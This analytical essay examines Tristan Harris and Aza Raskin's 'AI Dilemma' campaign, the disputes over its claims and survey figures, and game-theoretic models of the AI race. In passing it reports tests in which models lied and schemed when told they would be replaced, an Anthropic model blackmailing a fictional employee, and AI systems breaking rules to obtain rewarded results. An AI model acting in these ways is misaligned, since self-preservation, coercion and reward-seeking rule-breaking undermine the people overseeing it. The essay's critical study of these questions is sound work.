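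Harris also moved closer to the AI safety writers. In 2023 he and Raskin had set aside the danger of an AI that escapes control. He later told the TED audience that he used to be sceptical of such stories, but that recent tests had shown models lying and scheming when told they would be replaced. This complicates his framework, as he acknowledged, because both directions assume that somebody can control the AI, and who owns it matters much less if nobody can.

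An example from Hammond shows that the image of a path does little to determine how society should respond. He asks people to imagine that everyone suddenly has glasses that see through walls and clothes. Society could get used to nudity, line its houses with copper, or let only the government keep the glasses, and it would probably do some of each. Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, applied the Center's scheme to the example, describing the result as chaos if everyone has the glasses and dystopia if only the state does.

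But Hammond drew conclusions that Harris would not. He thought some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, so the task was to limit and govern it. His first recommendation was that the United States and its allies do whatever it takes to keep their lead in AI. Hammond's narrow path requires racing China, whereas Harris wants countries to stop racing. Both can say they are avoiding chaos and dystopia, much as Schmachtenberger's readers could agree on a third attractor without knowing how to reach it.

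As first steps, Harris proposed restrictions on manipulative AI companions for children, product liability, protection for whistleblowers and a campaign against mass surveillance. For larger change, he argued that if everyone knows that everyone else finds the present course insane, "the rational choice is to coordinate". That is not enough in the two-lab example, because both labs already understand the outcome and each still gains by rushing. Shared alarm could help indirectly, by persuading voters and governments to change the incentives to rush. Harris's own precedents worked this way. The nuclear test ban, which he cited again, needed treaties and monitoring as well as fear.

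### *The AI Doc* and the Human Movement

In 2023 Harris and Raskin wanted an equivalent of *The Day After*. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, in which Harris appears, is the nearest thing so far. It opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. The Center for Humane Technology, in *"The AI Doc" Opens Friday*, described it as a shared experience, urged readers to bring friends, and provided a discussion guide.

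The film premiered at the Sundance festival in January. According to Silverstein's *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026), the filmmakers spoke to about 140 people in preparation and interviewed more than 40 on camera, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Musk and Zuckerberg declined. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was about to become a father, and the film follows him as he asks whether AI will leave his child a decent world.

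Raskin says the film explains how the race to deploy AI creates catastrophic risks. Silverstein, writing for the festival, described the swings between dread and optimism, job losses, deepfakes and the director's family, but did not mention a race. One writer's impressions are weak evidence, but they suggest that people can watch a film that includes this argument and mainly remember other parts.

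The Center used the release to launch what it calls the Human Movement, along with a report, *The AI Roadmap*. Harris and Raskin introduced both in the Center for Humane Technology's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. The roadmap has seven principles, including accountability for harm, human dignity and limits on concentrated power. For each, it proposes changes in social norms, laws and product design. Pete Furlong, one of the Center's policy analysts, said these changes reinforce one another, because public expectations make it easier to pass laws, laws push companies towards safer designs, and safer products change what people expect.

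Harris presented the laws as ways to avoid living in a bad film. A "No WALL-E" law would protect people's attention, and a "Prevent Her" law would stop companies from designing chatbots to seem human. A "No HAL 9000" law would keep AI out of sensitive infrastructure unless its makers could verify that people can control it. He said laws were necessary because "you have to bind to these multipolar traps". He and Raskin had left out that technical term in 2023, but it is now part of the Center's public campaign.

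The method has moved away from metacrisis thought, though. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, argued that no single solution would be enough and that small wins can build on each other. Passing one law for each bad film is close to the whack-a-mole that Raskin once warned against, but it is much easier to achieve. Harris counted nine states that had introduced bills against legal personhood for AI and 45 that had acted on sexually explicit deepfakes. Of the Center's proposals, liability comes nearest to treating a shared cause, since it would make many kinds of carelessness more expensive at once.

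The Human Movement is looser still. Harris and Raskin included employees who threaten to resign over mass surveillance, voters who question candidates before the midterm elections, people who turn their phone screens grey, and a passenger who puts down a phone to smile at a baby. This breadth makes the movement easy to join, but changes in personal phone use give labs no reason to slow down, so it could grow very large without affecting the race.

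Boycotts are more promising, and Harris had discussed their economics with Hagens that month. Hagens doubted that a few million people cancelling $20 subscriptions would matter to companies spending so much. Harris replied that ChatGPT had about 50 million subscribers, by his estimate, and that OpenAI needed to show investors growth, so losing subscribers would hurt it more than losing their fees. He cited Anthropic's recent refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, after which many people switched to Anthropic's app. He said downloads rose about 290 percent in one interview and 250 percent in the other. If customers reliably reward restraint, they change companies' incentives, as Boeree hoped they would. Harris conceded that boycotts would not end the arms race.

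The ecological part of the account has almost disappeared from the campaign. Harris still spoke of technology that respects the society and biosphere it depends on when he talked with Hagens, whose subject is ecology, and he wanted AI applied first to repairing environmental damage. For general audiences, he talks about protecting humans. One reader of the Center's announcement objected to this focus on humans, asking what had happened to the plants, the fish and the star-nosed mole, and complaining that people were destroying "the substrate of everything that lives here".

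In the same conversation, Harris credited Schmachtenberger twice, once for the phrase "enlightenment or bust" and once for the saying that a problem well stated is half solved, also the title of the Center's 2021 episode. He still credits Schmachtenberger when he talks to people who know the name.

Wider audiences mostly hear about the AI race. On 19 September 2026, Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026) ran a full interview with Harris under the title "A Race To Recklessness?" It followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with people's lives. Harris had used the phrase on NBC in March 2023 and again at TED in 2025, so its return shows that he kept using it more than that anyone else adopted it. The news around it had changed, though, because the head of Anthropic had called for companies to slow down together between the recording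 and the broadcast.

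## The objection that the message misinformed people and excused the companies

The talk reached a large audience that had no easy way to check it, and several AI researchers thought it misled people. They raised factual objections, saying Harris and Raskin described language models as if they had wills of their own and relied on a misleading survey. They also objected on moral grounds that frightening stories can make a product look more powerful than it is, and that blaming a machine or the AI race can take attention away from the companies that build AI and the people it already harms.

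### The senator's tweet

On 26 March 2023, two days after the Center for Humane Technology released the talk as a podcast, Senator Chris Murphy tweeted that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. He ended the tweet with "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

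The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom* cites an unnamed source who said Murphy got the claim from Harris and Raskin's presentation. The wording makes that very likely. According to the transcript at The Singju Post, Harris said the new models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He added that ChatGPT was better at chemistry than many systems trained for that purpose, and that it could help someone make nerve gas.

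Murphy introduced some of the errors himself. Raskin had said that the chemistry was "just in the model", but Murphy said it wasn't built in. The speakers had also said that they did not mean the systems had minds or goals, yet Murphy described a chatbot making a decision. Still, listeners are more likely to remember a vivid phrase like "taught themselves" than a disclaimer from several minutes earlier. Raskin was more careful when he described a model that learned to answer questions in English and could then answer them in Persian too. He mentioned that it had already read text in many languages. A similar sentence about chemistry would have prevented most of the confusion.

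Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Murphy on Twitter, "Every sentence is incorrect." In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell (2023) explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model of its training text, which included a lot of chemistry. Nothing inside it decides to learn anything. She was right about where the knowledge came from, but "every sentence" went slightly too far. OpenAI had not set out to build a chemistry program, and Harris worried that a model could gain a dangerous skill along with useful ones without anyone noticing. VICE's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* accepted that developers do not train these models for every task they can perform. It also reported that chemists found ChatGPT's knowledge "superficial and often wrong".

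Murphy replied that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech", according to Gizmodo (2023). He was "pretty sure" of his premise that handing so many human tasks to AI could be disastrous. He later said he had been using shorthand, and that his critics wanted to bully politicians out of regulating. Melanie Mitchell found this strange, because many of the critics wanted stricter rules for technology companies. One of them, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Gizmodo that the industry "desperately needs" regulation.

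The harshest criticism came from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". He told VentureBeat that the message was disinformation and "an organized campaign of fear-mongering", although he thought Murphy was sincere. He said he did not know who was behind it, but mentioned "a show-and-tell in D.C. and San Francisco with deep fakes" and newspaper essays by people who should know better. He seems to have meant Harris and Raskin's tour and their essay with Harari.

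The tour was organized, but disinformation means deliberate deception, and Venkatasubramanian offered no evidence of that. His stronger point was about priorities. He said that an automated system was leading tax authorities to audit Black taxpayers at three times the rate of white ones, a problem that has nothing to do with chatbots becoming sentient. He also warned that people would get hurt if a suicide hotline used ChatGPT. Harris later blamed competition between AI companies for teenage suicides, so the two men were worried about some of the same harms.

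### Half of AI researchers

The chemistry claim spread much less widely than Harris's claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. When Raskin repeated the plane comparison on NBC, Lester Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to the forum post *Video Link*.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. To keep the survey short, it gave many questions to only some respondents. Only 162 people answered the question about how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 10 percent.

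Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticized the claim in her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She cited Melanie Mitchell's point that "half of AI researchers" meant 81 people, and added that some of them were students. She also objected that the survey question was vague and gave no time frame, and that AI Impacts received money from organizations already worried about AI.

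AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that it assigns questions at random, so the people who get a question are a fair sample of everyone taking the survey. This is a good answer to the complaint about numbers, since pollsters describe entire countries from samples of about a thousand. If 81 of 162 randomly chosen people give a particular answer, the true share in the whole group is probably between 42 and 58 percent.

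The larger survey that followed supports this reply. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The table compares the two surveys.

| What respondents estimated | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 149 answers, median 5% | 1,321 answers, 47% gave at least 10% |
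| Chance that it does so because people fail to control it | 162 answers, half gave at least 10% | 661 answers, 51% gave at least 10% |
| Chance that it does so within 100 years | Not asked | 655 answers, 41% gave at least 10% |
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad", for example extinction | 559 answers, 48% gave at least 10% | 2,704 answers, 38% gave at least 10% |

On the question Harris used, the share hardly changed when four times as many people answered. But he had picked the question with the highest result and left out the words about disempowerment. Weiss-Blatt also quotes a version that attributes the view to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers". That is wrong, because 738 is the number who answered any part of the survey. It would be accurate to say that between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers who replied in 2023, depending on the wording, gave at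 least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

A larger sample does not correct for the people who never replied, and in 2022 only 17 percent of those contacted did. If half of those who replied put the risk at 10 percent or more, but only a quarter of the others would have, the share among everyone contacted would be about 29 percent. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said he read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high.

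AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that people didn't join its survey to raise the alarm. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95 percent of people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who had given the subject little thought had the same median estimate, 5 percent, as everyone else. This last check is the most persuasive, because people with no interest in the subject are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm, but it cannot show how people like Dietterich would have answered.

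Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspected that senior researchers with full inboxes were less likely to reply than junior ones. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. Scientific American also reported that Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions left out how AI would cause extinction.

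The 2022 results suggest that people were guessing. The median estimate of the chance that AI would destroy humanity was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for AI in general. The first figure should not be higher, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain the gap. AI Impacts also suggests that a more detailed story can seem more believable.

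The plane comparison is misleading because an aircraft engineer who gives the odds of a crash has tests and accident records for a plane that exists, while the researchers were giving their impressions of machines that nobody had built. Grace and colleagues warn that knowing about AI does not make someone good at forecasting it. They also found that 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and that 55 percent blamed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of the research. Those answers came after the talk, but a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey that Harris relied on gave extremely bad outcomes no chance, and he did not mention this.

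A later survey by University College London appears to contradict AI Impacts. Karanam reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. AI Impacts points out that the London survey had a response rate of 4 percent. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the team collected its answers in mid-2024, before the arrival of models trained to reason through problems.

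Harris could therefore fairly have said that a large share of AI researchers take extinction seriously, but their answers did not establish how likely it was.

### How the talk's other claims have aged

According to The Singju Post, Harris later said the talk "tried to show that we could predict the future" with AI. Three and a half years is long enough to check some of the talk's claims, and the results are mixed.

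Raskin said that GPT models had developed theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, and had almost reached the level of a nine-year-old by November 2022. Michal Kosinski, a Stanford psychologist, had posted a matching result the month before the talk. He gave the models stories about people with false beliefs, such as someone who sees a bag labelled "chocolate" and doesn't know it contains popcorn. The November 2022 model solved 93 percent of them.

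Kosinski made the test harder in the version he published in 2024, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. A model also had to answer correctly when he changed the story so that the person knew the truth. The same November 2022 model solved only 20 percent of these tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds. Raskin's figure was wrong for the model he described, but he was right that the ability was improving quickly. It is still unclear whether the models reason about minds as children do, since both versions measured only their answers.

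The claim about sudden new abilities was partly right. Raskin said that models could not do arithmetic until they reached a certain size and then "boom", they could, and that nobody could predict when. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then 0.95, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3 percent to 33 percent and then 77 percent. The improvement looks sudden if researchers count only fully correct answers, but counting correct digits would have shown them gradual progress and let them see it coming.

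For someone using the model, though, a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the leap matters in practice. Developers also need to know which skill to measure before they can track it. Harris and Raskin were right that companies released models without knowing everything they could do, but wrong to suggest that nobody could ever predict a new ability.

Raskin's prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election" has failed so far. He meant that people would become figureheads, not necessarily that an AI would run for office. He predicted that "whoever has the greater compute power will win", partly because chatbots would befriend voters and persuade them over several years. Campaigns now use AI to write messages and make images, but people still stand for office, run the campaigns and vote. There is no evidence that computing power decides who wins.

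*Video Link* records that Raskin also told NBC that by the 2024 election people would be unable to tell real from fake. This was too sweeping. When New Hampshire voters received calls in a fake version of Biden's voice in January 2024, investigators traced the calls to a political consultant, whom the Federal Communications Commission later fined $6 million.

His prediction about persuasion was much better. He thought the technology of 2023 was already enough to build AlphaPersuade, his imagined system that could out-persuade any human. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, which was released five days after the talk. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64 percent of the time when they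 were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a person.

The human debaters were ordinary people recruited online, so the experiment did not test GPT-4 against expert persuaders. It also did not test whether the years of friendship that Raskin had in mind would sway voters more, because each debate lasted only minutes.

The claim that "AI makes stronger AI" has held up best. In 2023 Raskin had only early examples, such as a model that made a quarter of the programs it was given run two and a half times faster. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was writing more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described a case of AI helping to build its own successor, though the gain was small. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to write and test programs,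 sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened the training as a whole by 1 percent.

Raskin had also predicted a "double exponential", in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Progress has sped up, but companies have also spent far more on computers and staff, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration comes from AI improving AI.

Some of the critics' descriptions have aged badly. The Daily Beast compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, and Bender told Gizmodo that such systems are designed to mimic communication, "not to actually understand the language much less reason". People can still disagree about what understanding means, but anyone who expected little from these systems because they predict words would have been surprised by what they could do by 2026, and Harris and Raskin's audience would have been better prepared.

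### Fear, marketing and blame

The best-known statement of the moral objection concerned the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that argued that language models string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Bender and Margaret Mitchell wrote it with Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google's ethical AI team, and Angelina McMillan-Major, and all four rejected the letter. In a joint statement quoted by Melanie Mitchell, they warned that describing these systems as powerful minds makes people trust them too much and "misattributes agency". They mainly argued that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

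Their objection applies to parts of the talk. Saying that ChatGPT "taught itself" chemistry makes it sound as if nobody at OpenAI chose the training text, skipped a test or decided to release the result. Harris also said that companies were in the race "not because they want to be", which might suggest that nobody there was to blame.

But Harris and Raskin drew the opposite conclusion when they asked for companies to be held liable. Raskin compared a company that releases a model to a parent who must pay when a child breaks something in a supermarket. Harris wanted AI makers to bear the burden of proof, so that citizens would not have to show that a system was dangerous. When Gizmodo asked Bender about the Murphy affair, she wanted to know who is accountable when ChatGPT puts out false information. In their talk, Harris and Raskin held the company accountable.

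The critics had a better idea of what accountability requires. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and how they built their models, which Harris and Raskin did not ask for. Disclosure would make liability work better, because someone who sues over a biased hiring program must show what went wrong inside it, and that is very hard if the company keeps its data secret.

A race also does not excuse everything that happens in it. The example of the two labs explains why a careful person might rush, but not why a company would fight a rule that forced both labs to be careful. A chief executive who says that competition leaves no choice, and then lobbies against such a rule, is responsible for keeping the pressure to rush in place. Companies in a race can still take quick precautions. Raskin found the danger in Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old for one conversation,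 and Snapchat could have done the same before releasing the chatbot.

Murphy's later career is one small test of whether the message makes people lenient toward AI companies. He heard the talk's claims and repeated one inaccurately. He later met the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Perrigo, but by 2025 he was accusing the industry of fraud.

The charge that fear helps sell AI is harder to settle. VICE argued in 2023 that talk of superintelligence raises the companies' profits and helps them dismiss the bias and harm their systems cause. Bender told The Daily Beast that OpenAI would rather have politicians worry about "doomsday scenarios involving sentient machines" than about rules for its data. Anthropic faced the same suspicion in September 2026, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that the chance of human extinction within ten years was above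 10 percent and that the company had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people saw his statement as either a blunder or marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

A warning like this implies that the product is powerful, so a company can profit from it even if its employees sincerely believe it. But investors may also see it as a sign that the company could face strict regulation and enormous lawsuits, which could discourage them from buying shares. Axios also pointed out that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who does not run an AI company, puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent.

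Weiss-Blatt accuses Harris, who does not sell AI, of selling alarm about it, which she calls "Panic-as-a-Business". In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, published in April 2026, she reported that the Future of Life Institute had given the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She thought viewers of the documentary *The AI Doc* should know this, because the film places Harris between the pessimists and the enthusiasts and ends with his call to action. She also noted that its producers chose the subject after Harris approached them and they watched the "AI Dilemma". The grant is a good reason to doubt that Harris is neutral, but it does not affect whether his claims are true.

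Weiss-Blatt's most useful criticism was that the film repeated the chemistry mistake. The director asks whether anybody had taught an Anthropic model to blackmail a fictional employee, and Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, replies that "it learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt pointed out in Techdirt that the researchers had put heavy pressure on the model and gone through hundreds of prompts before getting this result. Ladish may be right that nobody trained the model to blackmail people, but an audience can't judge how worrying its behavior is without knowing how hard the experimenters worked to produce it.

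Other criticisms in her review are weaker. She objects to the film's claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, and she is right that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection cover AI products. But most of these laws apply after something has gone wrong, while a health inspector can close a kitchen before anyone gets ill. She also says that Harris argued against using AI to treat cancer. But few people would disagree with the remark she quotes, in which he said he would not accept a cure for his late mother if the only way to get it also led to everyone's extinction a year later.

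Weiss-Blatt ends by warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "racing ahead" while Western filmmakers make documentaries about doom. She calls this a real strategic threat. She rejects Harris's fears, but her own could excuse careless companies at least as easily as his.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics believed that attention is limited, and that every headline about extinction leaves less concern for people whom AI is harming today. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was a privilege that some people did not have. *Nature* made the same complaint in a June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editorial's advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

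Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. Most participants were in the United States, and 1,500 were in Britain. Each participant either saw no headlines or read five with short introductions. Depending on the group, the headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

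Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than those who had read nothing.

People who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gave the critics some support but narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of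 tests. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, but the experiment was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. The result does not seem to reflect any sympathy on Hoes's part with the people giving the warnings. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that she announced it by contrasting present threats with "sci-fi doom". In a University of Zurich press release, she concluded more soberly that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones.

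The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, so they can't show the effect of years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger separately, without having to choose between them. Newspapers and Senate committees do have to choose which dangers to discuss, and Venkatasubramanian was mainly worried about policymakers.

Harris's meeting with Biden in June 2023 is one piece of evidence about policymakers. By Harris's account, he and the other guests talked mainly about present harms, although he had spent the spring warning about extinction.

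Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about nearer dangers. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work on public campaigns and policy, argue that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The Center's later campaigns, which emphasize work and children's chatbots, fit these findings much better than the talk's plane analogy did.

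## Whether the AI race is a trap of this kind

Calling AI development a multipolar trap means claiming that each company gains by rushing, although all of them would be better off if none did. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, thinks rushing makes nearly everyone better off, so there is no trap to escape. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, thinks if AI is as dangerous as many people fear, rushing may be a mistake even for the lab that wins. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, accepts that companies are racing each other but worries that talk of a race between countries will start one.

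### Who gains when companies compete

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published in June, argues that a seller earns most by reaching as many customers as possible, so competition lowers prices until almost anyone can afford the product. His example is Tesla, which used the income from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that October, cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2 percent of the value it produces and the rest goes to society. If AI is similar, the public would lose far more from a slowdown than the labs would. Andreessen wrote that a slowdown would also cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

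The two-lab table leaves these customers out. Suppose its numbers are the profits of two petrol stations that can either keep prices high or undercut each other. Each earns 3 if both keep prices high and 2 if both undercut, but drivers get cheaper petrol when both undercut. Competition law forbids the owners to escape this prisoner's dilemma by agreeing on a price. A prisoner's dilemma is bad for the players, but it can be good or bad for everyone else. Harris thinks people outside the labs will suffer most of the harm from the AI race, and Andreessen thinks they will get most of the benefit.

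Nordhaus's estimate can't settle this, because a company that keeps little of the good it does may also pay for little of the harm. The answer depends on how dangerous the technology is, and Andreessen dismissed the worst danger, writing that AI "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a system can pursue a complicated strategy without being conscious. It cites incidents from the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get the result their training rewarded. Andreessen had also asked what evidence would show that a danger was near, which was a fair question in 2023, and incidents like these begin to answer it.

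Andreessen also had an objection to coordination that doesn't depend on AI being safe. He warned that big AI companies would use safety rules to shut out smaller competitors. Economists speak of "Baptists and bootleggers" when sincere reformers and people who stand to profit support the same law, as happened when the United States banned alcohol. Andreessen pointed to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and left the same banks larger. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* reports that he instead wanted to let big companies and start-ups build as aggressively as they liked, with no protection from competition for either.

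Safety rules could well have this effect, since small companies find it harder to pay for lawyers and testing. But some of the largest players later spent heavily to oppose regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Andreessen's own firm paid for a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. In August 2025, the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates with a "pro-AI agenda". If the leading labs expected regulation to protect them, one of OpenAI's leaders would have had little reason to join this effort.

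Andreessen also argued that only a totalitarian world government could stop AI, because it is just mathematics and code. This is a strong objection to banning all AI, but a much weaker one to slowing the leading labs, which need enormous data centres that inspectors could find. Rendall and colleagues expect such inspections to become less effective as better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with ordinary hardware. An agreement based on controlling chips might therefore delay the danger without permanently preventing it.

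Andreessen did fear one race. He said the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global AI dominance", and he wanted the United States to build as fast as it could to prevent this. He therefore accepted that rivalry between great powers can make AI dangerous, even though his remedy was to compete harder.

### When winning is also losing

Grace published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) three months before the "AI Dilemma" talk. She asked readers to check which game they were in before deciding that they had to race.

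In Grace's version of an ordinary arms race, a country spends 1 unit to build weapons, and a country with more weapons than its rival takes 10 units from it. Building is always the better choice. She then changed one rule, so that if anyone builds, everyone loses everything. Under that rule, a country never gains by building, however many rivals are tempted to do it. Grace called this a "suicide race", a phrase Tegmark also used in 2023 when he argued for a pause.

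Between these extremes, Grace supposed that building had a 50 percent chance of destroying everyone. A country that builds alone then loses 1 unit on average, compared with 0 if nobody builds, so it should hold back if its rival does. If the rival builds, a country that holds back loses 10 units whether the weapon works or goes wrong, while one that also builds loses 6 on average. Each country should therefore copy the other, and game theorists call this an assurance game because each side is willing to cooperate if it is sure the other will.

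Grace also built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival cares only about speed, and unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom. The other side should work only on safety, even though this gives up any chance of winning, because the rival can use half of its safety work. Making the rival's AI safer is worth more than an even chance of winning with an unsafe system. The example shows that a rival's haste is not enough to justify one's own, but it does not prove that labs should slow down, because Grace stressed that the answer changes easily with the assumptions.

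She also doubted that a profitable technology is impossible to resist. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement between them. American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Both cases show that people can leave a valuable technology alone, but neither is much like AI, because no government expected cloning or a vaccine to give it power over its rivals. The vaccine example also supports Andreessen's argument, since it suggests that excessive caution can lead to many deaths.

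Grace made a shorter case for general readers in *Time* in May 2023, and returned to it in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026). By then the usual reply was that the labs were obviously racing. She answered that people's racing doesn't show that it is in their interest. She compared the race to several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. A city can't learn whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers by watching other cities do this.

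### How much risk would end the race

To include Grace's point in the two-lab example, suppose that each lab that rushes has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the other, and that a disaster leaves both labs with −10 instead of their usual payoffs.

If lab B is careful, lab A gets 3 by being careful too. If lab A rushes instead, it gets 4 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 4 − 14*p*. Rushing is better only if *p* is below 1/14, or about 7.1 percent.

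If B rushes, A is in some danger even if it is careful, and gets 1 − 11*p* on average. If A rushes too, the labs avoid disaster only when both are lucky, so A gets 12(1 − *p*)² − 10 on average. Rushing is better for A only if *p* is below 1/12, or about 8.3 percent.

The table gives A's average payoff at three levels of risk.

| Risk from each rushing lab | B is careful: A is careful / rushes | B rushes: A is careful / rushes | Best choice for A |
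|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 / 3.30 | 0.45 / 0.83 | Always rush (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 8% | 3 / 2.88 | 0.12 / 0.16 | Copy B (assurance game) |
| 10% | 3 / 2.60 | −0.10 / −0.28 | Always be careful |

If each lab that rushed carried the 10 percent extinction risk that Harris cited from the survey of AI researchers, that risk alone would deter both labs under these payoffs, and they would not need a treaty.

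But the researchers were estimating the risk from AI as a whole. If two rushing labs together create a 10 percent risk, each contributes only about 5.1 percent, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. With more labs, each contributes even less. A trap can therefore persist even when everyone knows the total danger is high, because each lab compares its gain only with the risk it adds.

The exact thresholds mean little, because they depend on invented payoffs. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on LessWrong, assumes different ones. In its model, only the winner's AI matters, so a country that joins a race already under way adds no danger. Racing alone is worse than not racing once the risk of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold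 is 10 percent.

| Assumptions | Rushing always pays below | Rushing never pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lab example, disaster worth −10 | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| The same, disaster worth −100 | 0.96% | 0.98% |
| The same, disaster worth −2 | 17% | 25% |
| Grace's game, with the risk allowed to vary | 45% | 90% |
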